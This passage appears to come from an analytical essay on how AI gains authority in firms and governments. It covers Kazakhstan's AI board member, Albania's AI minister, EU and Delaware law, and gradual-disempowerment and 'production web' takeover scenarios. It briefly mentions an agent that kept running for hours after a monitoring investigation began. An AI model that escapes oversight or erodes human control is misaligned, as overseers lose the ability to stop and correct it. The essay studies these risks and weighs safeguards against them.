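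Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* records that SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held between its election and the end of 2025. Attendance doesn't show how it voted or whether its vote changed any result. On the current board of eight, SKAI can change a result only when the seven people split four to three. Media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana that people would write SKAI's prompts and that outsiders would never learn the wording.

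A vote of this kind gives SKAI a small share of formal authority, but not delegated authority as defined earlier, because SKAI cannot carry a motion unless several people vote the same way. Even that small share is legally doubtful. Ospanov points out that under Kazakhstan's company law a director "may only be a natural person", meaning a human being. The fund replied that a separate law lets its shareholder elect the board, but Ospanov notes that this law does not address who is eligible to be a director.

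The law also forbids directors to delegate their duties, and SKAI cannot sign a ballot. The board met in person only five times in 2025 and settled the rest by absentee voting. At least one of SKAI's six meetings must therefore have been absentee, and somebody presumably had to submit its vote. Ospanov asks whether doing so would count as delegation, and advises investors to seek written promises of compensation in case a court annuls a decision in which SKAI took part.

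Official descriptions of SKAI's status also differ. The fund announced it as an independent director, but Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of its sustainability report for 2025, lists only four independent directors, all human. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a chapter in the railway company's draft 2026 listing document, calls SKAI an additional member appointed "on a pilot basis". Investors can sue over misleading listing documents, so this cautious wording is probably more reliable than the announcement.

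Samruk-Kazyna is still developing AI assistants for procurement, finance, personnel and other work, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. SKAI therefore had a seat on the board before most of the fund's staff had an assistant of the same name. This fits the advice-first order, if SKAI's contributions affect decisions at all.

Before Kazakhstan's AI, another was described as voting on investments. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said it had given a vote to an algorithm called VITAL. Its managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, later told Nikkei that VITAL had observer status, but that the board had agreed not to invest in anything VITAL did not support. If the firm kept to this rule, VITAL had a veto, which gave it much more power than one vote in eight would.

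### A minister in Albania

Diella began as a chatbot that helped Albanians use government services online. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the state's information technology agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named it minister for public procurement and said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders, to free them from corruption. The president's decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so formal authority stayed with a person.

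Choosing which company will resurface a road is usually an operational decision, even when a minister makes it. If Diella had received the power that Rama promised, it would have had a minister's title and authority over thousands of routine purchases. That would support the bottom-up order, although the headlines suggested that AI had started at the top.

Diella has issued documents to citizens and appeared in a video address to parliament, but it is not publicly known to have awarded a tender on its own. A year after its appointment, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that prosecutors were investigating allegations that the agency that built Diella had rigged tenders. Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for the misuse of public money.

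The allegations are about people at the agency, not the software's decisions, but they still expose a weakness in the plan. Whoever sets the criteria the software uses to score bids can favor a company without touching any individual award, so automating the awards might shift corruption to the setting of criteria instead of ending it.

Rama has not abandoned the project. In September 2026 he told the United Nations that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). The first aim describes what the chatbot did before its promotion.

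### What the law requires for decisions about individuals

European law restricts automated decisions mainly by whom they affect, not by the organizational level at which they are made. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of an online loan application. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

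According to EU data protection authorities, a firm's refusals are still, in principle, "solely" automated if an employee merely clicks "approve" on each one. For human involvement to count, the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data.

In 2023 the EU Court of Justice extended the rule to some advice. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA said it only supplied scores and lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the lender often couldn't explain the score and the agency, which could, would have no duty to.

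In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lender had formal authority, but the court asked who had real authority. After this ruling, an organization cannot avoid Article 22 merely by calling its software advisory, which was the formal status of the tax administration's risk model in the Dutch benefits affair. National courts have to settle, as a question of fact, how strongly a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. They will need the kind of evidence that could also be used to measure Ada's influence.

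The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI in "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, promotion, dismissal, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and organizations that use them must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Developers must also make overseers aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

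For most of these uses, the rule was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed earlier that year to postpone it until December 2, 2027. Even then, the rule generally won't require a person to approve each decision. It also can't ensure that overseers notice mistakes, which managers often failed to do in Wiles and colleagues' experiment.

### Who may sit on a board

Delaware is the legal home of about two thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Its corporation statute puts a company's business under the direction of a board and requires each director to be a natural person, so an AI cannot be a director of a Delaware corporation. Some other legal systems let one company serve as a director of another, but an AI would not qualify under those rules either, because it is not a legal person.

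The rule applies only to the boards of corporations, so it would not by itself stop an investment firm from giving an AI a vote on an internal committee, as Ford imagines for Ada. Law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that software could control a limited liability company, another common type of American business, through its operating agreement, because the rules for these companies are more flexible. Courts have not endorsed this argument.

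Directors also have a duty to be loyal to the company and to inform themselves before they decide. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's supreme court found that directors had been grossly negligent when they approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting. They had relied on a 20-minute presentation and had not read the merger agreement. A board that approved an acquisition on a chatbot's recommendation without further inquiry could face a similar complaint.

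The threat is weaker than it sounds because Delaware, after that case, allowed companies to shield directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many have done so. Courts also presume that directors acted on an informed basis unless someone shows otherwise. The duty may encourage directors to use AI, because a long analysis in the board papers helps show that they informed themselves, whether or not they thought hard about it.

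Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. The provision on outside experts refers to persons, so it is uncertain whether a chatbot's advice would qualify. A consultant's report would probably qualify even if the consultant used the same chatbot to write most of it.

### What the law leaves open

The table applies these rules to the appliance firm, assuming that it is a Delaware corporation with customers and staff in the EU.

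| Use of AI | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act oversight rule, from December 2027 | Delaware company law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying another company's invoice | No | No | The firm may delegate it |
| Refusing a customer credit | Yes, if automated or if staff rely strongly on a score | Yes | The firm may delegate it |
| Dismissing a technician | Yes, if automated | Yes | The firm may delegate it |
| Setting the repair department's budget | No | No | The firm may delegate it, under the board's oversight |
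| Approving a merger | No | No | The directors, who must be people, have to approve it |
| Advising the chief executive on a merger | No | No | Only the general duties of executives and directors |

Other laws also apply, such as employment law to the dismissal and competition law to the merger. But the row for advice to the chief executive is nearly empty. She doesn't have to tell the board that she consulted a chatbot, keep her first opinion for comparison, or test the system's past advice. Korn Ferry's *The CEO's Hidden Helper* (2026) describes a chief executive who questioned an AI about an acquisition until after midnight and came away confident enough to go ahead. The consulting firm says that more chief executives are quietly turning to chatbots for decisions they used to discuss with colleagues. When an AI openly takes part in board meetings, the other directors at least know that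 its advice comes from a machine.

The law therefore favors parts of both the bottom-up and advice-first orders. Firms may give AI authority over operational decisions about things and money, such as stock orders and invoices, but AI may not hold a director's authority. This supports the bottom-up order, but it could also stop the process before it reaches the top, even if AI became more accurate than any director. Executives can adopt AI advice on strategy as fast as they want, as the advice-first order predicts.

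Regulation varies widely within the managerial level. A European firm that lets AI choose whom to promote or dismiss faces the strictest rules in the table, while one that lets AI divide up a budget faces almost none. If these rules influence what firms delegate, EU firms will probably hand over budgets before personnel decisions, and the difference will probably be smaller among American firms.

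The principle in the SCHUFA ruling has no equivalent for boards. The law can treat a credit score as the decision when a lender relies strongly on it to refuse someone a €5,000 loan, but it treats a $500 million purchase as the directors' decision even if they relied just as strongly on an AI. One justification is that shareholders can vote directors out, while a borrower has no say in how a lender is run. But shareholders who don't know that an AI shaped the purchase can judge the directors only by its results, which may take years to become clear.

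## What each order would mean for human control

People control organizations through formal rights, such as a shareholder's vote or a judge's power to block a decision, and through the leverage they have because organizations cannot run without their work. AI could weaken both, and the order in which organizations hand over different levels of decision-making affects which weakens first.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

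Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could slowly lose both kinds of control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the claim that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens educated and employed. Votes, strikes and boycotts also constrain institutions, but this dependence on people may matter more. It is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

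If AI then becomes better and cheaper than people at both labor and judgment, a firm that keeps people in charge will lose business to one that doesn't. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. People could lose control this way without any AI seeking power or any single large change, if managers and officials keep choosing what works best for their own organization.

Formal controls then weaken because they depended on leverage. A strike does little harm to a firm that hardly needs its workers, and a government that taxes AI companies instead of wages loses less by ignoring its voters. Elections and oversight boards may continue, but voters and board members may need AI to explain the decisions they are supposed to check. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, whose rulers depend less on their citizens. The comparison has limits, since Norway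 was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

Finally, one weakened institution cannot easily make up for another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone from taxes on AI profits. People would then get their income from a government that no longer depends on them. They might live comfortably but have little say or, in the worst case, be unable to get the land, energy and food they need to survive.

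The paper expects pressure on decision-makers at all levels and does not claim that any level goes first. Its examples include politicians asking AI which laws to pass and AI choosing suppliers. It proposes tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. Either order could therefore lead to disempowerment. The bottom-up order would mainly remove workers' leverage, because AI would replace them. The advice-first order could leave everyone employed while the people with the formal right to decide stop deciding for themselves.

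Some critics doubt the argument's first step, that institutions already serve people well. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied 1,779 US policy questions and found that average citizens had little influence of their own once the analysis accounted for wealthy people and organized interest groups. If that is right, people have less control to lose than the argument implies.

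Kulveit and colleagues claim only that AI threatens whatever alignment institutions have with people, not that institutions are just or satisfy everyone. This is reasonable, since even brutal governments have needed people to farm, fight and keep records, which limited how badly they could treat them. But doubts about how well institutions serve people still matter for remedies, because a legislature that rarely responds to most voters is less likely to protect them from AI.

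### If AI gains authority from the bottom up

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call their version of the bottom-up order "pyramid replacement". Firms first stop hiring for entry-level jobs because AI does the work more cheaply. As AI improves, they lay off the staff above, then middle managers and eventually executives. The "curse" is that companies and governments that earn their income from AI have less reason to invest in people, as can happen in oil states.

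Pyramid replacement describes who loses a job but doesn't specify who holds authority. Even if senior people still approved everything AI did, the firm could lose control in two ways.

The firm might run short of people who know enough to make good decisions. IMD's *Cull or cultivate?* (2026) cites a *Business Insider* report that the accounting firm PwC would have nearly a third fewer entry-level associates in the United States by 2028. Umoh's *If entry-level jobs disappear, who becomes a CEO?* (2026) warns that such cuts could reduce the supply of future leaders.

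Hiring fewer juniors need not cause a shortage of senior staff. If a firm promotes one in 20 of its juniors to partner and then hires a third fewer, it can keep the same number of partners by promoting about one in 13. What the remaining juniors learn matters more. An accountant who has only approved AI's invoice matches may not learn to spot a false invoice, as she would have by matching thousands by hand, and the firm might not find out until she becomes finance chief 15 years later. Firms could teach these skills deliberately, as airlines do with flight simulators, but they would have to pay for training that juniors used to get by doing useful work.

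Leaders could also lose the staff who inform them and sometimes refuse their orders. Suppose the appliance firm's chief executive wants to ship heaters with a known fault. She needs an engineer to sign the test report, a warehouse manager to release the stock and drivers to deliver it. Any of them could object, delay or call the regulator. If AI agents do these jobs and simply follow instructions, she has more power over the firm. She may also know less about it, because nobody in the warehouse tells her that customers are returning the heaters. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about governments, which have to worry that soldiers and police will refuse orders.

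Human staff are not a reliable check, however. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for four years even though government lawyers had warned that its calculations lacked a legal basis. AI may also resist bad orders. Park gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic four business decisions about physical safety, and neither switched to favoring the riskier option, even when told that the company was close to bankruptcy. But the models were only giving advice, so this doesn't show that they would refuse to carry out an order. Employees also decide individually what they will refuse to do, while the company that trains a model can change what every copy of it will refuse.

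Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios leave out resistance and conflict. They include many feedback loops that make matters worse and almost none that slow the process. This objection is strongest when applied to the prospect of mass job losses. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–1812, and farm laborers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organize.

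Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger worker protections than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control over how companies use AI. Countries are therefore more likely to follow different paths, some of which could reverse, than to slide into disempowerment together.

This makes a smooth decline implausible, but doesn't show that the resistance would succeed. The machine breakers achieved little that lasted. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed them, and each layer of staff that AI replaces leaves fewer people whose strike would hurt. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to help governments stop unrest early. They also argue that countries that limit AI could fall behind those that don't, so that people would have the least control in the most powerful economies.

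There is also a good case that the bottom-up order is safer. Most operational mistakes are small, and they happen often enough for the firm to learn from them. The firm can give AI a low spending limit, see where it fails, and raise the limit only when the results justify it, much as a bank does with a new loan officer. Experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that frequent, visible mistakes also make people less likely to keep trusting a bad system.

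But small mistakes can add up, so someone has to track their total cost. Software that overpays every invoice by $20 costs the appliance firm $2 million over 100,000 invoices, even though no single error is worth a clerk's time.

The firm must also be able to take the work back from AI, which may become hard even when each decision is easy to undo. A firm can often reverse a payment within days, but it can't quickly rebuild an accounts department it closed ten years ago.

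### If AI advice reaches the top first

An AI adviser can control much of a decision without making it. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion article by a technology executive, gives the example of a procurement director who chooses from a ranked list of suppliers. Before she sees the list, the system has already selected the suppliers and ranked them.

Omissions are the hardest of these influences to detect. A director can check a wrong price, but she can't tell from the page that a supplier is missing.

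In *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, Hill (2026) explains how a decision can go wrong even when everyone involved did competent work. Suppose an analyst reports moderate confidence that option A is best if demand stays high and a certain supplier remains available. An AI system summarizes the analysis, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and the executive reads only that option A is best. Hill calls this loss of caveats "qualification attrition". If each of four rewrites has an 80% chance of keeping a caveat, the caveat reaches the executive about 41% of the time.

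The result is what Hill calls a "formation–authorisation gap", the difference between what someone would need to know to approve a decision soundly and what the person approving it can see, understand and challenge. The gap existed before AI, because human staff also drop caveats. AI can widen it by producing more summaries that look complete, and producing them faster.

Hill offers a theory but has not tested it. One proposed experiment would give executives the same analysis with and without its caveats. If the gap doesn't lead to more poorly supported decisions once researchers account for the quality of the analysis, Hill accepts that the theory adds little.

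The choice of supplier also shapes the advice. Park uses the term "behavioural feasible set" for the range of recommendations that a firm can get from a model after its developer has trained it to follow certain values. Formally, the set contains every pattern of recommendations within a distance κ of the model's baseline, which is how often it makes each recommendation when nobody is pressing it. Park measures this distance with a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

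Suppose a model normally recommends option B with probability p, where p is at least one half. To make it favor option A instead, κ must be greater than −½ ln(4p(1−p)). This threshold rises from 0.51 when p is 0.9 to 1.61 when p is 0.99, so a model that almost always recommends B is much harder to shift to A.

Nobody outside the AI company can observe κ, so Park measured how the models behaved. In one scenario, contamination in a food factory was below the legal limit but rising. The model could recommend halting production, which fits the usual aims of alignment training, or continuing and monitoring the levels. Park asked each question 50 times under neutral conditions, then 50 times under each of three pressures: shareholder returns, a financial crisis and competition. Each case in the table is one combination of scenario and pressure, and the table includes only scenarios in which the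 model at first favored the option that fits alignment training or was evenly split.

| Model | Cases | Cases in which pressure reversed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before alignment | 30 | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after alignment | 57 | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 60 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 2% |

Park also had the two Llama versions rank five groups by priority in eight business decisions. Before alignment, the model put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers 8%. Afterward, it put shareholders first 28% and customers 42%. Alignment changed which group the model ranked first most often but hardly made the ranking more balanced.

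These were small models, and the pressures were brief. Park did not test whether a detailed company policy would have changed the answers, so the results don't rule out a firm getting a different recommendation. It can also be useful for a model to keep its answer under pressure, as when it recommends halting a contaminated production line. The difference between suppliers matters more for control, because a firm that replaces one model with another, or whose supplier updates the model, could change its priorities without a board vote. Park recommends repeating such tests after every update.

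Firms might even welcome this. If the sales and safety departments keep arguing, a model that reliably favors safety can end the argument. Park suggests that firms may therefore hand over their most disputed decisions and gradually lose the ability to settle disputes themselves. Nobody has yet tested this idea either.

Rivals that use the same few suppliers may also receive similar advice. Hill cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which AI help made short stories better but more alike. Strategies might converge in the same way. If five appliance makers ask the same model which country to enter next, all five could enter a market with room for two, although the advice would have been good for any one of them alone. But consultants already sell similar advice to competing firms, and each firm's own data should make the answers differ.

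The advice-first order may be safer because the board can still reject a recommendation, change suppliers or stop asking, and the staff are still in place to keep the firm running. AI could also improve oversight. A director who receives 400 pages the night before a meeting could ask an AI to find the assumptions that management left out, and shareholders could do the same with the annual report. But the right to refuse protects the firm only if someone can tell when to use it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, busy leaders can lose real authority while keeping that right.

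A common objection to gradual disempowerment also relies on good advice. Leaders want to keep their power. If AI reliably serves the person using it, a chief executive can ask whether a planned change would leave her powerless and get an honest answer. Shareholders and voters can do the same. On this view, people with trustworthy advisers will see the danger coming and stop it.

Kulveit and some of his co-authors have answered this objection in online discussions. They expect many advisers to serve the institution instead of the person nominally in charge. They also point out that leaders ignore good advisers today, and that a warning doesn't help much if heeding it means losing to a competitor. They expect a group that tells its AI to win to outcompete a group that tells its AI to win while keeping people in charge. The critics reply that an AI could compete just as hard for the second group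 and still leave the final say to its members.

Much of this disagreement is about whether keeping people in charge sets a firm back once or every year. A firm that stays 5% smaller than its rival can survive indefinitely, but one that falls 1% further behind every year will be about 40% smaller after 50 years.

For operational decisions, the cost seems to be ongoing, because a clerk's wages add $4 to every invoice. For an acquisition, even a careful review costs little compared with the sum at stake, unless the delay loses the deal. The objection is therefore more convincing for people at the top of organizations than for everyone else. Executives and large shareholders might keep control with the help of good advisers, while clerks, and perhaps most voters, lose it.

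Supporters of the disempowerment argument also point to the British monarchy, which kept its titles as ministers took over its powers. Critics answer that kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution rather than gradually and quietly. The history shows that formal authority can long outlast real authority, but it gives little reason to expect the change to go unnoticed or uncontested.

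### If AI takes over management first

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells stories in which AI leads to human extinction, though no single person or machine causes it. One begins when companies buy management software that studies their finances and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them, and it soon replaces managers at every level, including chief executives. Firms that don't adopt it go out of business.

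Automated firms then prefer to deal with one another because they can agree on trades faster. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies run by people. Critch and Russell (2023), whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, argue that firms in such a web would no longer have a commercial reason to protect human well-being. The web could keep growing until it damaged things people need to live.

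This story combines the two orders. The software starts as an adviser and gains authority over managerial decisions while people still do much of the physical work. That could be especially bad for human control, because middle managers report problems to executives as well as passing instructions down. Without them, a chief executive would see only what the software reported, and warehouse staff would receive only its orders. The firm could lose this check even if relatively few people lost their jobs.

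A firm's owners bear only part of the harm it does. This weakens the objection that an automated firm can be just as efficient and still serve its shareholders, who presumably want to stay alive. If a factory earns an extra $10 million by causing $100 million of pollution damage, and its shareholders suffer $1 million of that damage, they still gain $9 million.

Governments deal with this problem today by regulating pollution, so the story also requires regulators to fail. They might be too slow, or too dependent on the automated firms for revenue. Critch and Russell say that regulatory foresight and coordination would be the key to preventing this outcome.

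Kulveit and colleagues also quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. The estimate is a personal judgment rather than the output of a model. Early experience with AI managers gives little sign of the story's first stage, since the AI running Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco had to be reminded of its own attendance policy. But AI is improving quickly, and one badly run shop is weak evidence of what management software will be able to do in a few years.

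### Which safeguards suit which order

Limits on what AI may do are most useful when it has the authority to make decisions. When it only gives advice, a person already approves the decision, so requiring a second approval adds little. That person needs a way to judge the advice.

| Safeguard | AI with authority over operations | AI advising on strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Approval thresholds | Cap each payment and the daily total | Little help, because a person already approves |
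| Independent information | Check a random sample of finished work | Get an analysis from people who have not seen the AI's |
| Records of overrides | Find the kinds of case in which the AI fails | Compare each person's first view with the final decision |
| Reversible steps | Delay payments and introduce changes in stages | Run a pilot or buy a small stake first |
| Retained human skill | Have staff keep doing part of the work | Have directors and analysts keep forming their own views |

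An approval threshold can limit losses even if nobody reads carefully. If the firm's software limits unapproved payments to $5,000 per invoice and $100,000 a day, a faulty agent can lose at most $100,000 a day through them until someone notices. Without the daily cap, an agent could split a large payment into small ones that need no approval. Human approval above the threshold is less dependable. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers missed more than half of the errors planted in the documents they approved.

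Independent information has the best experimental support. Hill cites Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design forced them to think, for example by making them decide before they saw the advice. Participants liked these designs less, which may make firms reluctant to use them. Shaw and Nave also found that rewards and feedback led people to reject more wrong answers. Both groups ran experiments with simple tasks and did not test their methods on board decisions.

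A second opinion helps most when it comes from a different source. If two advisers each miss a serious flaw 20% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 4% of the time. If they run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, both will miss it 20% of the time. Hill predicts that one challenge based on separate evidence will do more good than several reports built on the same assumptions, but has not tested this.

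Overrides are easy to record, but there is little evidence that recording them improves decisions. The World Economic Forum article suggests recording what the AI ranked, filtered and summarized, as well as who approved the result. It also warns that oversight becomes ceremonial if managers have to defend every departure from a recommendation. Managers will probably agree with the AI if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a page of writing. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove that bias.

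Reversible steps work even when nobody knows whether the AI is right. Hill suggests that if the person approving a decision can't get an adequate explanation of it, making the commitment smaller or easier to undo may be better than adding paperwork. The appliance firm could buy a tenth of the competitor before deciding on the rest. Some decisions don't allow this, and a reversible step still needs someone to reverse it in time. In the OpenAI monitoring incident, the agent kept running for hours after a person had begun to investigate.

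Skilled people also make mistakes when given bad advice. Hill cites Gaube and colleagues (2021), who found that wrong advice on chest X-rays misled physicians at every level of expertise, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human radiologist. Hill also cites Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), who reviewed experiments and found that people and AI working together did not, on average, outperform the better of the two alone. Retaining experts is therefore not enough without some way to make their judgment independent.

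At the operational level, a firm can use one inexpensive safeguard to estimate the AI's error rate and keep at least one employee in practice. The appliance firm could have a clerk check a random 5% of its 100,000 invoices without seeing the AI's decision. At $4 each, that would cost $20,000 a year. Whether such practice would preserve good judgment for decades is unknown.

Cost matters because competition can push firms to drop safeguards. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, since firms have more reason to get around a limit when it sacrifices more value. A $20,000 review of a sample of invoices is much more likely to survive than a $400,000 review of every invoice. For an acquisition, delay matters more than cost, because a separate human analysis could take weeks and a rival bidder that skips it can move first. A rule requiring every bidder to get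 one would remove that disadvantage, at least among firms under the same law.
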